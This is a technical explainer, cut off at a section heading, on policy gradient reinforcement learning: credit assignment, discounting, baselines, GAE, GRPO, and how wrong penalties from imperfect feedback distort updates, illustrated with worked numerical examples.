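# Wrong penalties and credit assignment in policy gradient training

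## What a policy gradient update does with a reward

Policy gradient methods are algorithms in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. After each attempt, the algorithm makes the actions just taken somewhat more or less likely, depending on the rewards that followed. Researchers use these methods to train simulated robots to walk and to improve the mathematical reasoning of large language models. The rewards often come from an imperfect source, such as a hand-written rule or an automatic answer checker, which occasionally gives a good action a negative reward. The effect of this wrong penalty on learning depends on how the algorithm assigns rewards to individual actions.

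### The terms, and a task with four decisions

The learner, or agent, acts in steps. At each step it observes a state, its current situation, and takes an action. Its policy is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state. Here the policy is a table or a neural network, and θ is the set of adjustable numbers in it. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that is often zero. An episode is one complete run. In the video game Breakout, an example from Grosse and Ba's *CSC421/2516 Lecture 20*, the state comes from the pixels on the screen, the actions are keystrokes and the rewards are points. For text generation, Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, treat the prompt plus everything written so far as the state, and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action.

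Late rewards usually count for less than early ones. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, and the return from step t is the discounted sum of what follows:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward that follows the action at step t.

Suppose a task has four decisions, at t = 0, 1, 2 and 3. A wrong choice at any of them ends the episode with a reward of 0. Four right choices lead to a single reward of +1 after the last one. With γ = 0.9, the returns at the four steps of a successful episode are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The first choice was as necessary as the last, but it has the smallest return because the reward comes three steps later.

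### The REINFORCE update

*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) presented REINFORCE, the update from which most later methods descend. The name is an acronym for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility", which describes the formula fairly well.

The derivation takes a few lines, and Grosse and Ba give a compact version. Write τ for a whole episode, p(τ) for its probability under the current policy and R(τ) for its total reward. The aim is to raise the expected total

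J = Σ p(τ) R(τ)

where the sum runs over all possible episodes. Changing θ changes how probable each episode is, but not what it earns, so the gradient (the direction in which θ should move to raise J fastest) is ∇J = Σ R(τ) ∇p(τ). No agent can compute this sum directly, because it would have to run through every possible episode. The rule for differentiating a logarithm offers a way out. Since ∇log p = ∇p / p, it follows that ∇p = p ∇log p, and therefore

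∇J = Σ p(τ) R(τ) ∇log p(τ).

The policy gradient is an average over episodes weighted by their probability, so an agent can estimate it by running some episodes, computing R(τ) ∇log p(τ) for each and taking the mean.

One simplification remains. The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for the states that follow. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on θ. The update after one episode is then

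θ ← θ + α R(τ) [∇log π(a₀|s₀) + ∇log π(a₁|s₁) + …]

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s and α is a small step size. Each ∇log π(a|s) is the direction in which θ must move to make that action more likely in that state. A positive multiplier moves θ that way and a negative one moves it the opposite way, by an amount proportional to the multiplier. The algorithm has no other information about whether the action was any good.

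In Williams's version for multi-step problems, a single reward arrives at the end of the episode, and every action in the episode gets the same multiplier. He proved that the average update points along the true gradient, but acknowledged that the method learns very slowly because it works by "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times". Individual runs can also fail even though the average update is correct. The simplest two-action algorithm in the family always settles permanently on one action, and has a nonzero probability of settling on the inferior one, even though its expected movement at each step is towards the better one.

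Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, put the gradient in a form that works action by action. Let Q(s,a) be the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Their policy gradient theorem is

∇J = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) Q(s,a)

where d(s) weights each state by how often, and how early, the policy reaches it. The formula contains no derivative of d(s), which is a little surprising. In the four-decision task, a better first choice brings the agent to the second decision more often, and one might expect the gradient to need a separate term for that. It does not, because Q for the first choice already counts everything that follows from it. The practical gain is that Q can come from anywhere. REINFORCE plugs in the return that the agent happened to observe, but a learned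 estimate can take its place, and Sutton and colleagues proved that an estimate of a suitable form leaves the gradient exact.

### Earlier rewards and baselines

The update as derived multiplies each action's ∇log π(a|s) by the total reward of the episode, R(τ), including rewards that arrived before the action. Those earlier rewards only add noise, because the action cannot change them. At any state the probabilities of the available actions sum to 1, so their gradients sum to 0, and therefore ∇log π(a|s) averages to 0 over the policy's own choices. A reward from before step t is already fixed when the agent chooses at step t, so multiplying by it leaves the average at 0. The proof in OpenAI's *Extra Material* likewise separates the rewards that came before the action from the rest. Only the earlier rewards drop out, since later ones may depend on which action the agent took. Each action's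 multiplier R(τ) can therefore be replaced by Gₜ, the return from that step onward.

The same argument permits subtracting a reference value, or baseline, from the return. As long as the baseline b(s) depends on the state and not on the action just taken, its contribution averages to zero and the expected gradient doesn't change. Individual updates, though, can change a great deal. Grosse and Ba use the example of a program that guesses which digit an image shows. With rewards of 0 for a wrong guess and 1 for a right one, wrong guesses change nothing and right guesses become more likely. Adding 10 to both rewards leaves the task the same, but every guess now becomes more likely whenever the program makes it, the right ones only slightly more so. If 10 is instead subtracted from the original rewards, giving −10 and −9, even a correct guess becomes less likely each time it occurs. Over many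 samples the program still comes to favour the correct guess, because wrong guesses are penalised more. A baseline between the two rewards avoids this problem, and Williams noted that in a simple two-output case any such baseline makes every update move towards the better output.

The ideal reference point is hard to identify. A natural candidate is the state value V(s), the average return that the policy earns from state s. Subtracting it from Q gives the advantage,

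A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s),

which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. Mishra and colleagues describe V(s) as the baseline that minimises variance, the scatter of individual updates around their mean. That is not quite right. Williams had already reported that the minimum lies at a different quantity, which is harder to estimate, and that simulations by Peter Dayan found only a slight gain in speed from using it. V(s) is a good choice in practice all the same.

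Algorithms differ mainly in where they get the baseline. Plain REINFORCE can do without one, but its updates are then noisy. Actor-critic methods get the baseline from a critic, a second model trained to predict the return from each state. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long a common choice for language models, is an actor-critic method. It combines the critic's predictions with observed rewards using generalized advantage estimation, which the next section covers along with discounting.

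For a large language model a critic is expensive. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a language model for mathematics, points out that the critic is typically about as large as the model under training. It is also hard to train well, since the reward usually arrives only at the last token while the critic has to make a prediction at every one. The paper's alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of n outputs for the same question, scores them with rewards r₁ to rₙ, and gives output i the advantage

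Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the version with one reward per output, every token of output i gets this same number. The paper's training run used 64 outputs per question. The full method also limits how far one update can move the policy and adds a term that holds the model close to a reference copy, but neither affects the advantage itself.

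The group mean breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the action, because output i's own reward is part of the mean. This does little harm, since subtracting the full mean gives exactly (n − 1)/n times the result of subtracting the mean of the other outputs. The expected direction of the update stays the same and only its length shrinks. Dividing by the standard deviation is a further departure because it changes how much weight each question receives, and Mishra and colleagues leave it out when they derive GRPO from REINFORCE. They also point out that when all outputs in a group earn the same reward, subtracting the mean makes every advantage zero, so the model learns nothing from that question.

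### The four decisions, worked through

Suppose each decision offers two options and the policy has one adjustable number w for each decision. The probability of the right option is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). All four numbers start at 0, so every p starts at 0.5 and an episode succeeds one time in sixteen. The derivative of the chosen option's log-probability with respect to w is 1 − p if the option is right and −p if it is wrong. The step size is α = 1, which is larger than usual but makes the changes easy to see.

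Suppose the agent now happens to make four right choices. Without a baseline, each w rises by its return times 0.5. The last two columns show the same episode with a perfectly accurate critic.

| Decision t | Return | New probability of the right choice (no baseline) | State value before the update | Return minus state value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.729 | 0.590 | 0.046 | 0.683 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.600 | 0.101 | 0.709 |
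| 2 | 0.9 | 0.611 | 0.225 | 0.675 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.622 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All four right choices become more likely, with the largest increase for the last one. Together, these changes raise the chance of a successful episode from 6.25% to about 13.5%. A failed episode has a return of 0 at every step, so without a baseline it changes nothing, and the agent learns only from its rare successes. With the critic, a wrong choice at the last decision gets 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, so the agent learns from that failure too.

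The last column also shows how noisy an estimate from a single episode is. The true advantage of the right first choice is only about 0.046, because under the starting policy seven out of eight episodes that begin with that choice still fail later. This episode succeeded, so its estimate was 0.683. The estimates approach the true value only when averaged over many episodes.

GRPO would treat the same success differently. If one of four attempts in a group succeeds, with undiscounted rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each decision in the successful attempt then gets an advantage of +1.73, and each decision in the failed attempts gets −0.58.

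The fall in the table's weights depends on the convention used. The table follows the REINFORCE rule as Sutton and colleagues state it, which weights each action by its return alone. Their theorem for the discounted return from a fixed starting state also weights a state reached at step t by γᵗ, and Mishra and colleagues include that factor in the update. With it, every decision in this episode would have the same weight, γᵗ × γ³⁻ᵗ = γ³, or 0.729.

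### Feedback that only approximates the goal

So far the reward has measured the real objective directly, with +1 for success. Many real tasks have no such reward, or give it so rarely that learning stalls. Designers then add heuristic feedback, which is a reward or penalty from a rule, a person or a program that approximates the real objective. A chess program might lose a point for every piece that its opponent captures. A warehouse robot might lose a point whenever its arm touches anything except the box it should fetch. For a language model that solves mathematics problems, a program might compare the final answer with a stored solution and return −1 if they do not match.

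Each of these is usually sensible but can produce a wrong penalty, which is a negative signal for an action that is better than its alternatives under the real objective. The chess program loses a point for a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate. The robot is penalized for nudging aside a carton that blocks the only path to the box. The language model answers "0.5", but the checker returns −1 because the stored solution is "1/2".

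The update treats a wrong reward the same way as a correct one. It multiplies ∇log π(a|s) by the reward, after discounting and subtracting any baseline. A negative reward does not necessarily do damage. In the digit-guessing program with rewards of −10 and −9, the right answer still scored better than the wrong ones. A penalty can do damage when it falls on the good action but not on its alternatives. What does the update do when a good action receives a negative number, and how far does the effect extend to earlier actions?

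## How discounting passes credit back to earlier actions

How far a penalty reaches back depends on how the algorithm divides a late reward among the actions that came before it. Marvin Minsky raised this as the credit assignment problem in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961). A program that wins a long game has made "a vast number of internal decisions", in Minsky's phrase, and the win alone does not show which deserve the credit. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), who quote the phrase in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also collect half a dozen later definitions of the problem. Researchers agree on the problem informally, but they still have no settled mathematical definition of credit.

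In the 1980s Richard Sutton developed temporal-difference methods, which assign credit based on time. They give each state a number, called its eligibility trace, that rises by 1 when the agent visits the state and then shrinks by a constant factor at every step. When an outcome is better or worse than predicted, the algorithm corrects the prediction for every earlier state in proportion to its current trace. The correction is large for recent states and shrinks to almost nothing for distant ones. The agent can make these corrections during the episode, without storing the whole episode.

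If the trace shrinks by a factor of γ per step, a state visited k steps ago has γᵏ of its trace left. The discounted return gives the same weight to a reward k steps later. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) notes that this match is deliberate, with the trace applying the discount backward from the reward and the return applying it forward from the action. REINFORCE and the methods derived from it multiply each action's gradient by one number, and the discounted return became the standard choice.

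### The weight of a delayed reward

The weight γᵏ halves every ln 0.5 / ln γ steps, so small changes in γ near 1 matter a great deal.

| γ | Half-life | Weight after 20 steps | Weight after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 steps | 0.12 | below 10⁻⁴⁵ |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 0.82 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 0.98 | 0.37 |

Discounting passes penalties back in the same way as rewards. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a penalty of −1 lowers the return for the action taken 20 steps earlier by about 0.82, whether or not that action contributed to the penalty.

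### Two reasons to discount

If a reward tomorrow is worth less than the same reward today, the discount factor γ is part of the task, and the agent should maximise the discounted sum. Nota and Thomas (2019) say in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that few real tasks are like this. A researcher who trains a program to play a video game usually cares about the final score, where a point in the last minute counts as much as a point in the first.

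Most researchers discount anyway, because it reduces noise. Suppose the reward at every step contains independent random noise with a variance of 1. Over 1,000 steps, the undiscounted return has a variance of 1,000. With γ = 0.99 the variance is about 50, and with γ = 0.9 it is about 5. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) explicitly uses discounting for this purpose. Its objective is the undiscounted total, and γ is a setting of the algorithm that lowers variance but adds bias, meaning an error that remains however many episodes the agent collects. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more dangerous than variance, because more data can average out noise, while a biased update may settle on a poor policy even with unlimited data.

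Nota and Thomas illustrate the bias with an agent that can take a reward of 1 immediately or a reward of 2 two steps later. At γ = 0.5, the later reward is worth 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, so the agent learns to take the immediate one. With γ above about 0.71, it would learn to take the larger reward, but a longer delay would require a higher γ.

Schulman and colleagues give a condition under which the bias stays small. They define the response of an action as the difference it makes to the expected reward l steps later:

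χ(l) = E[rₜ₊ₗ | sₜ, aₜ] − E[rₜ₊ₗ | sₜ]

The undiscounted advantage is the sum of all these differences, and the discounted advantage is the same sum with weights γˡ. Discounting roughly cuts the sum off after 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 steps at γ = 0.99. That does little harm if the action's effects have died out by then. A walking robot that places a foot badly will stumble within a second or so, but an agent that forgets to pick up a key may not lose reward until it reaches the door, possibly much later.

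### The factor that most code leaves out

If the objective is the discounted return from the start of the episode, the exact gradient contains two discounts:

∇J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) Q(sₜ,aₜ) ]

The action value Q discounts later rewards back to step t, and the outer factor γᵗ discounts step t back to the start of the episode. Most code keeps the discount inside Q and drops γᵗ.

With both discounts, every action before a given reward gets the same weight, as in the four-decision task. The usual description, in which credit fades with distance from the reward, therefore applies to the shortened update, which leaves out γᵗ.

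One practical reason to drop the factor is that the agent would otherwise learn almost nothing from the later part of a long episode. At γ = 0.99, the factor multiplies every update at step 500 by 0.0066. In 2014, Philip Thomas asked whether the update without the factor is still the gradient of any function. For tasks that continue indefinitely instead of being split into episodes, he found a condition under which a related algorithm follows the gradient of the average reward per step. He left the question open for tasks with episodes.

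Nota and Thomas answered it, and their proof uses what amounts to the four-decision task cut down to two decisions. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the right choices, controlled by the parameters w₁ and w₂, and let p₁′ and p₂′ be the rates at which they change with those parameters. The expected shortened update has two components:

- for w₁: γ p₁′ p₂
- for w₂: p₁ p₂′

If these were the slopes of a single smooth function, the first would change with w₂ at the same rate as the second changes with w₁. The two rates are γ p₁′ p₂′ and p₁′ p₂′. They differ whenever γ is below 1, so no such function exists.

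That alone does no damage, because both components are positive here and both right choices become more likely. In a more worrying example from the paper, the agent has one parameter, which sets the same probability p of choosing action A over action B in every state, and γ is 0. In the first state, A earns +1 and B earns −1. In the second state, which every episode reaches, A earns −2 and leads to +100, while B earns +2 and leads to −100. Always choosing A is better with or without discounting, since it gives a total of 99 instead of −99 and a first reward of 1 instead of −1. But with γ = 0, the shortened update uses only immediate rewards and gives both states full weight. The first state pushes the parameter up by 2p(1 − p) and the second pushes it down by 4p(1 − p), so the agent ends up choosing B every time. The factor γᵗ would have removed the second push. Nota and Thomas chose γ =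 0 for simplicity and state that similar examples exist for long tasks with γ at 0.99 or higher. The shared parameter is less contrived than it looks, because states share parameters in any neural network.

How much this matters in practice is unclear. Nota and Thomas reviewed the eight policy gradient algorithms in stable-baselines, a popular software library, and found that all eight omit the outer factor. Only one of the eight accompanying papers mentions the omission, and two contain false claims about the gradient. Yet these algorithms work well on many tasks, and Nota and Thomas call the reason an open question. Their theorem also covers only the plain update with exact action values, and full algorithms such as PPO differ from that update in several ways.

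In the October 2026 revision of their paper, Nota and Thomas say that the shortened update need not be the gradient of an objective, and in one-step episodes it is. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) overstates the result by reporting it as a proof that the update is not the gradient of any objective. The 2022 paper's suggestion to treat the update as a biased approximation to the undiscounted gradient is more useful, and Schulman and colleagues also use the update this way.

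### Generalized advantage estimation

The discounted return still contains the noise of every later step within its horizon. Schulman and colleagues reduce it further with the help of a critic. Let V be the critic's prediction of the discounted return from each state. The one-step error

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

measures how much better the step turned out than the critic predicted. If the critic is accurate, δₜ is on average equal to the advantage of the action. If V(sₜ₊₁) is wrong, so is the estimate.

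Adding the next error reduces this dependence:

δₜ + γδₜ₊₁ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²V(sₜ₊₂) − V(sₜ)

When two consecutive temporal-difference errors are added, with the second discounted, the critic's prediction for the middle state cancels. The resulting estimate contains two observed rewards, and the remaining future prediction carries a smaller weight. A sum of k errors contains k observed rewards, so longer sums depend less on the critic and contain more noise.

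Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) averages the sums of all lengths. It gives a sum of length k the weight (1 − λ)λᵏ⁻¹, where λ is a number from 0 to 1, and these weights add up to 1. The error k steps ahead appears only in sums longer than k, whose weights total λᵏ, and in each of them it carries the discount γᵏ. The average is therefore

Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

When λ = 0, only the first error remains. When λ = 1, the sum equals the discounted return minus V(sₜ), so the critic serves only as a baseline.

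At γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, a surprise 20 steps later has a weight of 0.29, compared with 0.82 for γ alone. The weight's half-life falls from 69 steps to about 11. A reward that the critic already predicted is not a surprise, so these weights don't apply to it. The table gives the advantage of each right choice in the successful episode of the four-decision task, with γ = 0.9, to show the difference the critic makes.

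| Decision t | Untrained critic (V = 0), λ = 0 | Untrained critic, λ = 0.95 | Accurate critic, λ = 0 | Accurate critic, λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.046 | 0.609 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.731 | 0.101 | 0.659 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.855 | 0.225 | 0.653 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Setting λ = 0 recovers the true advantages from a single episode if the critic is accurate. When the critic is untrained, the first three decisions initially get no credit, and credit reaches them only over many episodes as the critic improves. With either critic, a high λ passes some credit back immediately, but the estimates retain much of the episode's random variation.

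γ and λ look similar in the formula, but a γ below 1 biases the update even with a perfect critic (if the aim is to maximize the undiscounted total reward), while a λ below 1 adds bias only when the critic is wrong. Consistent with this, Schulman and colleagues found that the best λ was lower than the best γ. On a pole-balancing task, averaged over 21 runs, the best results came with γ between 0.96 and 0.99 and λ between 0.92 and 0.99. For a simulated two-legged robot learning to run, over nine runs, the best ranges were 0.99 to 0.995 for γ and 0.96 to 0.99 for λ. When the robot had to stand up from the floor, λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 did about equally well, so the benefit of a lower λ depends on the task.

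### When delay is a poor guide to cause

All these methods decide by time alone how much of a later reward or surprise reaches an action. Harutyunyan and colleagues accept delay as a reasonable but rough guide to cause and effect. Suppose an agent picks up a key, wanders for 200 steps, and then opens a door to a reward. At γ = 0.99, the pickup gets a weight of 0.13, and the last aimless step before the door gets nearly 1. Over many episodes, the credit for aimless steps averages out because the reward comes equally often after a left turn and a right turn, but the credit for picking up the key stays discounted. Raising γ to 1 would remove the discount, but it would also let in all the noise from the 200 steps between.

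*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) moves the reward to the steps that made it likely. It trains a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs, to predict an episode's total reward from the steps so far. Each step's new reward is the change in this prediction. A correction at the end makes the new rewards add up to the original total, so the best policy stays the same even if the predictions are poor.

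In the four-decision task, with no discounting and under the starting policy, a perfect predictor would predict 1/8 after the first right choice, then 1/4, 1/2 and 1 after each further right choice. The redistributed rewards are 0.125, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. If the last choice is wrong, its reward is −0.5 and the rewards for the three earlier choices don't change. The last decision still gets the largest share because it settled the most uncertainty, not because it came last.

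Arjona-Medina and colleagues first tested RUDDER on three artificial tasks with delayed rewards, with 100 trials each. In one task, the agent moves around a grid for 20 steps, but only the first two moves affect the reward. The right pair of moves loses 50 points immediately and gains 150 at the end, while any other pair gains 50 immediately and nothing later. RUDDER learned this task faster than every other method in the comparison, including temporal-difference learning and several forms of reward shaping (p < 10⁻¹⁷), and its lead grew exponentially with the delay.

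The paper then tests PPO with RUDDER added on 52 Atari games, with three runs per game. The combination learned faster than plain PPO on 32 games and slower on 20. It had the higher final score on 29 games, and plain PPO had the higher score on 23. This advantage is modest compared with the one on the artificial tasks, which were designed to expose the weaknesses of the other methods. The gains were clearest in four games selected for their delayed rewards, such as *Bowling*. The paper acknowledges that RUDDER may not help when rewards come promptly, and that errors in the predictions can create spurious rewards.

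**Hindsight credit assignment.** Harutyunyan and colleagues look back from the outcome instead. Let h(a|s,s′) be the probability that the agent took action a in state s, given that it later reached state s′. Dividing it by the policy's ordinary probability π(a|s) shows how relevant the action was. Suppose the policy picks up the key half the time, but in 90% of the episodes that reach the reward the agent had picked it up. The ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. For a left turn that makes no difference, both probabilities are equal and the ratio is 1. A later reward enters the advantage with the weight

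(h(a|s,s′) / π(a|s) − 1) γᵏ

which is 0.8γᵏ for picking up the key, −0.8γᵏ for leaving it and 0 for either turn. One episode can thus update the actions that the agent did not take as well. The discount is still in the formula, but the irrelevant rewards have dropped out, and with them much of the noise that made a low γ attractive.

The paper reports learning curves for three small diagnostic tasks, each averaged over 100 runs with γ = 1. In one task, the first choice determines whether the last step brings a reward or a penalty, and the steps in between give random rewards with a standard deviation of 2. This noise hurt the performance of a standard actor-critic method that used full returns. Hindsight credit based on states performed best as the noise increased. Hindsight credit based on the total return did no better than the standard method, because the total includes the noise.

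Outside such small tasks, the agent must learn h from its own episodes. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this as ordinary supervised learning, but lists how to do it efficiently from limited data as an open question. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, warns that knowing the outcome in hindsight does not by itself separate luck from contribution.

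**COCOA.** Looking back from states can credit an action for a reward it did not cause. Suppose two corridors lead to the same room, where a robot finds a reward half the time whichever way it came. If the state includes mud that the left corridor leaves on the robot's wheels, then when the wheels are muddy, h is 1 for the left corridor and 0 for the right. Since the robot chooses each corridor half the time, the ratio for the left one is 2, and it gets full credit for any reward that follows. These errors cancel over many episodes, but they make the method as noisy as REINFORCE.

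Counterfactual contribution analysis (COCOA), which Meulemans and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks back from the reward instead of the state. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) gives its weight as

P(u | s, a) / P(u | s) − 1

where u is a description of the later event, usually the reward itself. In the corridor example this is 0.5/0.5 − 1 = 0, as it should be. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) likewise credits the change with reducing spurious credit, though it adds that COCOA needs a learned model to answer its counterfactual question. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, which proposes a competing method, checks COCOA against five desirable properties. COCOA gives no credit to actions without a causal effect, but it may also give none to some actions that have one, and its credits need not add up to the total return.

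### Language models: no discount, but a decay through λ

For language models the usual choice is γ = 1, which Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) describe as common practice in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*. This is reasonable because a response has a finite length and normally earns one reward, at its last token, so there is no long series of noisy rewards to suppress. In a long response, a discount would also shrink the signal for early tokens to almost nothing. At γ = 0.99, the first token of a 2,000-token response would receive about two billionths of the original reward.

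A value much closer to 1 avoids that, but the return still depends on length. With γ = 0.9999 and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the discounted return from the first token is 0.82 for a correct response of 2,000 tokens and 0.45 for one of 8,000. The longer response has as high an expected return only if it is at least 1.8 times as likely to be correct, for example 91% instead of 50%. This strongly pushes a model that solves hard problems by reasoning at length towards short answers. If wrong answers earn −1, the push is towards longer responses on questions that the model cannot solve, because the return for a wrong response is −0.82 at 2,000 tokens but only −0.45 at 8,000.

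Setting γ to 1 does not stop the decay if λ stays at 0.95, its usual value in robotics and video games. The final reward then reaches a token k places earlier with weight 0.95ᵏ, which halves about every 14 tokens and falls to 0.00004 after 200. Yuan and colleagues studied this effect in PPO on long chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model and tested it on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. With standard settings, its responses became much shorter early in training, and it solved only 5.6% of the problems.

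Yuan and colleagues found two causes, and neither involves γ. Responses became shorter because the critic was initialized from a reward model trained to score complete responses, which gave lower scores to unfinished ones. The critic's predictions therefore rose as a response went on, and these increases added up to inflated advantages for the early tokens. Training the critic beforehand on responses from a fixed policy stopped the collapse in length. The other cause was the decay through λ, which also affects the critic's training targets. With λ = 0.95, the targets at the start of a long response contain almost no direct information about the final reward. Yuan and colleagues set λ to 1 for the critic and kept it below 1 for the policy.

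With both changes the score rose to 41.9%, compared with 35.8% for GRPO under the same limit of about 8,000 tokens. The paper's headline score of 49.0% comes from a run with twice that limit, so it cannot be fairly compared with the 5.6%. Without the separate λ values the score was 29.4%. The paper presents this as evidence that the separation matters, but a run with λ = 1 for both policy and critic has the same score and matches on two of the three other measures. The comparison run probably used λ = 1 throughout. If so, the ablation shows that the policy does better with λ slightly below 1, but it does not show how much the decay harmed the critic.

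The results for the policy are clearer. With λ = 1 for the critic, the scores were 34.3% at a policy λ of 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. A policy λ of 0.95 can work despite a half-life of only 14 tokens because a critic that has learned to predict the final reward changes its prediction when a token makes success more or less likely. The policy can learn from that change within a few tokens, long before the reward arrives.

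## What a wrong penalty does to the update

A program learning the video game Pong earns +1 when its opponent misses the ball and −1 when the program misses. Suppose it returns a difficult ball at frame 50 and then misses an easy one at frame 150. The −1 makes every action in the rally less likely, including the good return. The usual defense of this method is that the error averages out over thousands of rallies. The program wins more often after a good return than after a weak one, so the updates that encourage good returns outweigh those that discourage them.

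Suppose the program wins 60% of rallies after a good return and 50% after a weak one. Without discounting, the average reward is 0.2 after a good return and 0 after a weak one. 40% of good returns still get −1, but after about 200 rallies of each kind, the difference of 0.2 is twice its standard error (the typical size of a chance error).

In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy criticized this way of learning. He described a model that reaches the right answer to a mathematics problem after several wrong turns. The update then reinforces the wrong turns along with everything else. "It's terrible. It's noise," he said. The noise makes learning slow and computationally demanding, but using more attempts reduces it.

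More attempts don't correct a wrong reward. Suppose a programmer dislikes jerky play and subtracts 0.5 whenever the paddle moves at full speed, which difficult returns require. The good return now averages −0.3 and the weak one still averages 0. Extra rallies only make the estimate of this difference more precise, and the program learns to play weak returns.

### Which errors average out

The policy gradient theorem shows where the line falls. Let ē(s,a) be the average error that faulty feedback adds to the return after action a in state s. The average update is then

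Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) [Q(s,a) + ē(s,a)]

where Q is the correct action value and d(s) weights the states as before. Any part of ē that is the same for all actions in a state drops out, just as a baseline does. The rest remains, however many episodes the agent collects. In the unmodified Pong game ē is 0, because the score is correct and only its assignment to single actions is noisy. A rule that penalises only the good action makes ē negative for that action and 0 for its alternatives.

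The strongest proven results about averaging are for bandits, tasks in which the agent faces the same single decision again and again. *Small steps no more* (2025) studies the plain policy gradient update without a baseline, with random but bounded rewards. It proves that the policy converges with probability 1 to the action with the highest mean reward, for any constant step size, provided no two actions have the same mean. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) had already proved convergence with constant step sizes and without the usual devices for controlling noise, but its proof required a step size small enough for the given problem.

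The theorem guarantees that the agent ends up with the action that has the highest mean reward, even when rewards are noisy. But this is the mean of the rewards the agent receives, including any wrong penalties. If wrong penalties push the best action's mean below that of another action, the agent ends up with the other one.

*Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (2021) considers a harsher case, in which an adversary can rewrite the rewards and state transitions in a fraction ε of all training episodes. Even with infinite data, no algorithm can then consistently find a policy whose shortfall from the best one is smaller than some constant times ε. If the value function is linear, the paper's own algorithm guarantees a shortfall of order ε^(1/4). With 1% of episodes corrupted and constants ignored, the guarantee is 0.32 and the lower limit is 0.01, so the guarantee is fairly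 weak. These bounds describe the worst case, and a faulty rule will often do less harm because its errors aren't chosen to do the most damage.

### A penalty on the third decision

Suppose that in the four-decision task, again with γ = 0.9, a faulty rule subtracts 1 whenever the agent makes the right choice at t = 2. The table compares the returns for three episodes in which the first three choices are right.

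| Decision t | Success, no penalty | Success, with penalty | Wrong last choice, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.729 | −0.081 | −0.81 |
| 1 | 0.81 | −0.09 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With the penalty and no baseline, a completely successful episode makes its first three actions less likely. If every probability starts at 0.5 and the step size is 1, as before, one such episode raises the chance of success from 6.25% to 7.3%, and all of that gain comes from the last decision. Without the penalty, the chance would have reached 13.5%.

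The episode with the wrong last choice does more damage. It changed nothing without the penalty, but now it lowers the probability of three right choices and cuts the chance of success to 2.9%. Under the starting policy, this episode is exactly as likely as a success.

A simple rule covers the general case. Let the penalty be p, and let a reward of 1 follow d steps later. The return of the penalised action is

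γᵈ − p

which is negative whenever p exceeds γᵈ. For a reward 20 steps away, the limit is 0.12 at γ = 0.9 and 0.82 at γ = 0.99. A penalty of 0.5 therefore gives a return of −0.38 with the lower discount factor and +0.32 with the higher one. A designer who chose 0.5 because it is half the final reward might not expect the discount factor to decide the matter.

If no other rewards intervene, an action k steps before the penalised one has a return of γᵏ(γᵈ − p). Discounting brings this return closer to zero for earlier actions but never changes its sign. In the example with γ = 0.9, the action ten steps before the penalty still has a return of −0.13.

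Small penalties also add up. Suppose a rule wrongly subtracts 0.01 from each of the 100 actions that lead to a reward of 1. The undiscounted total is 0. At γ = 0.99, the return of the first action is about −0.27, because the reward comes 100 steps later and is discounted more than the penalties.

Some penalties are harmless because a later reward fully offsets them, as in potential-based shaping. The faulty rule in this example adds no later reward to offset its penalties.

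### What a baseline changes

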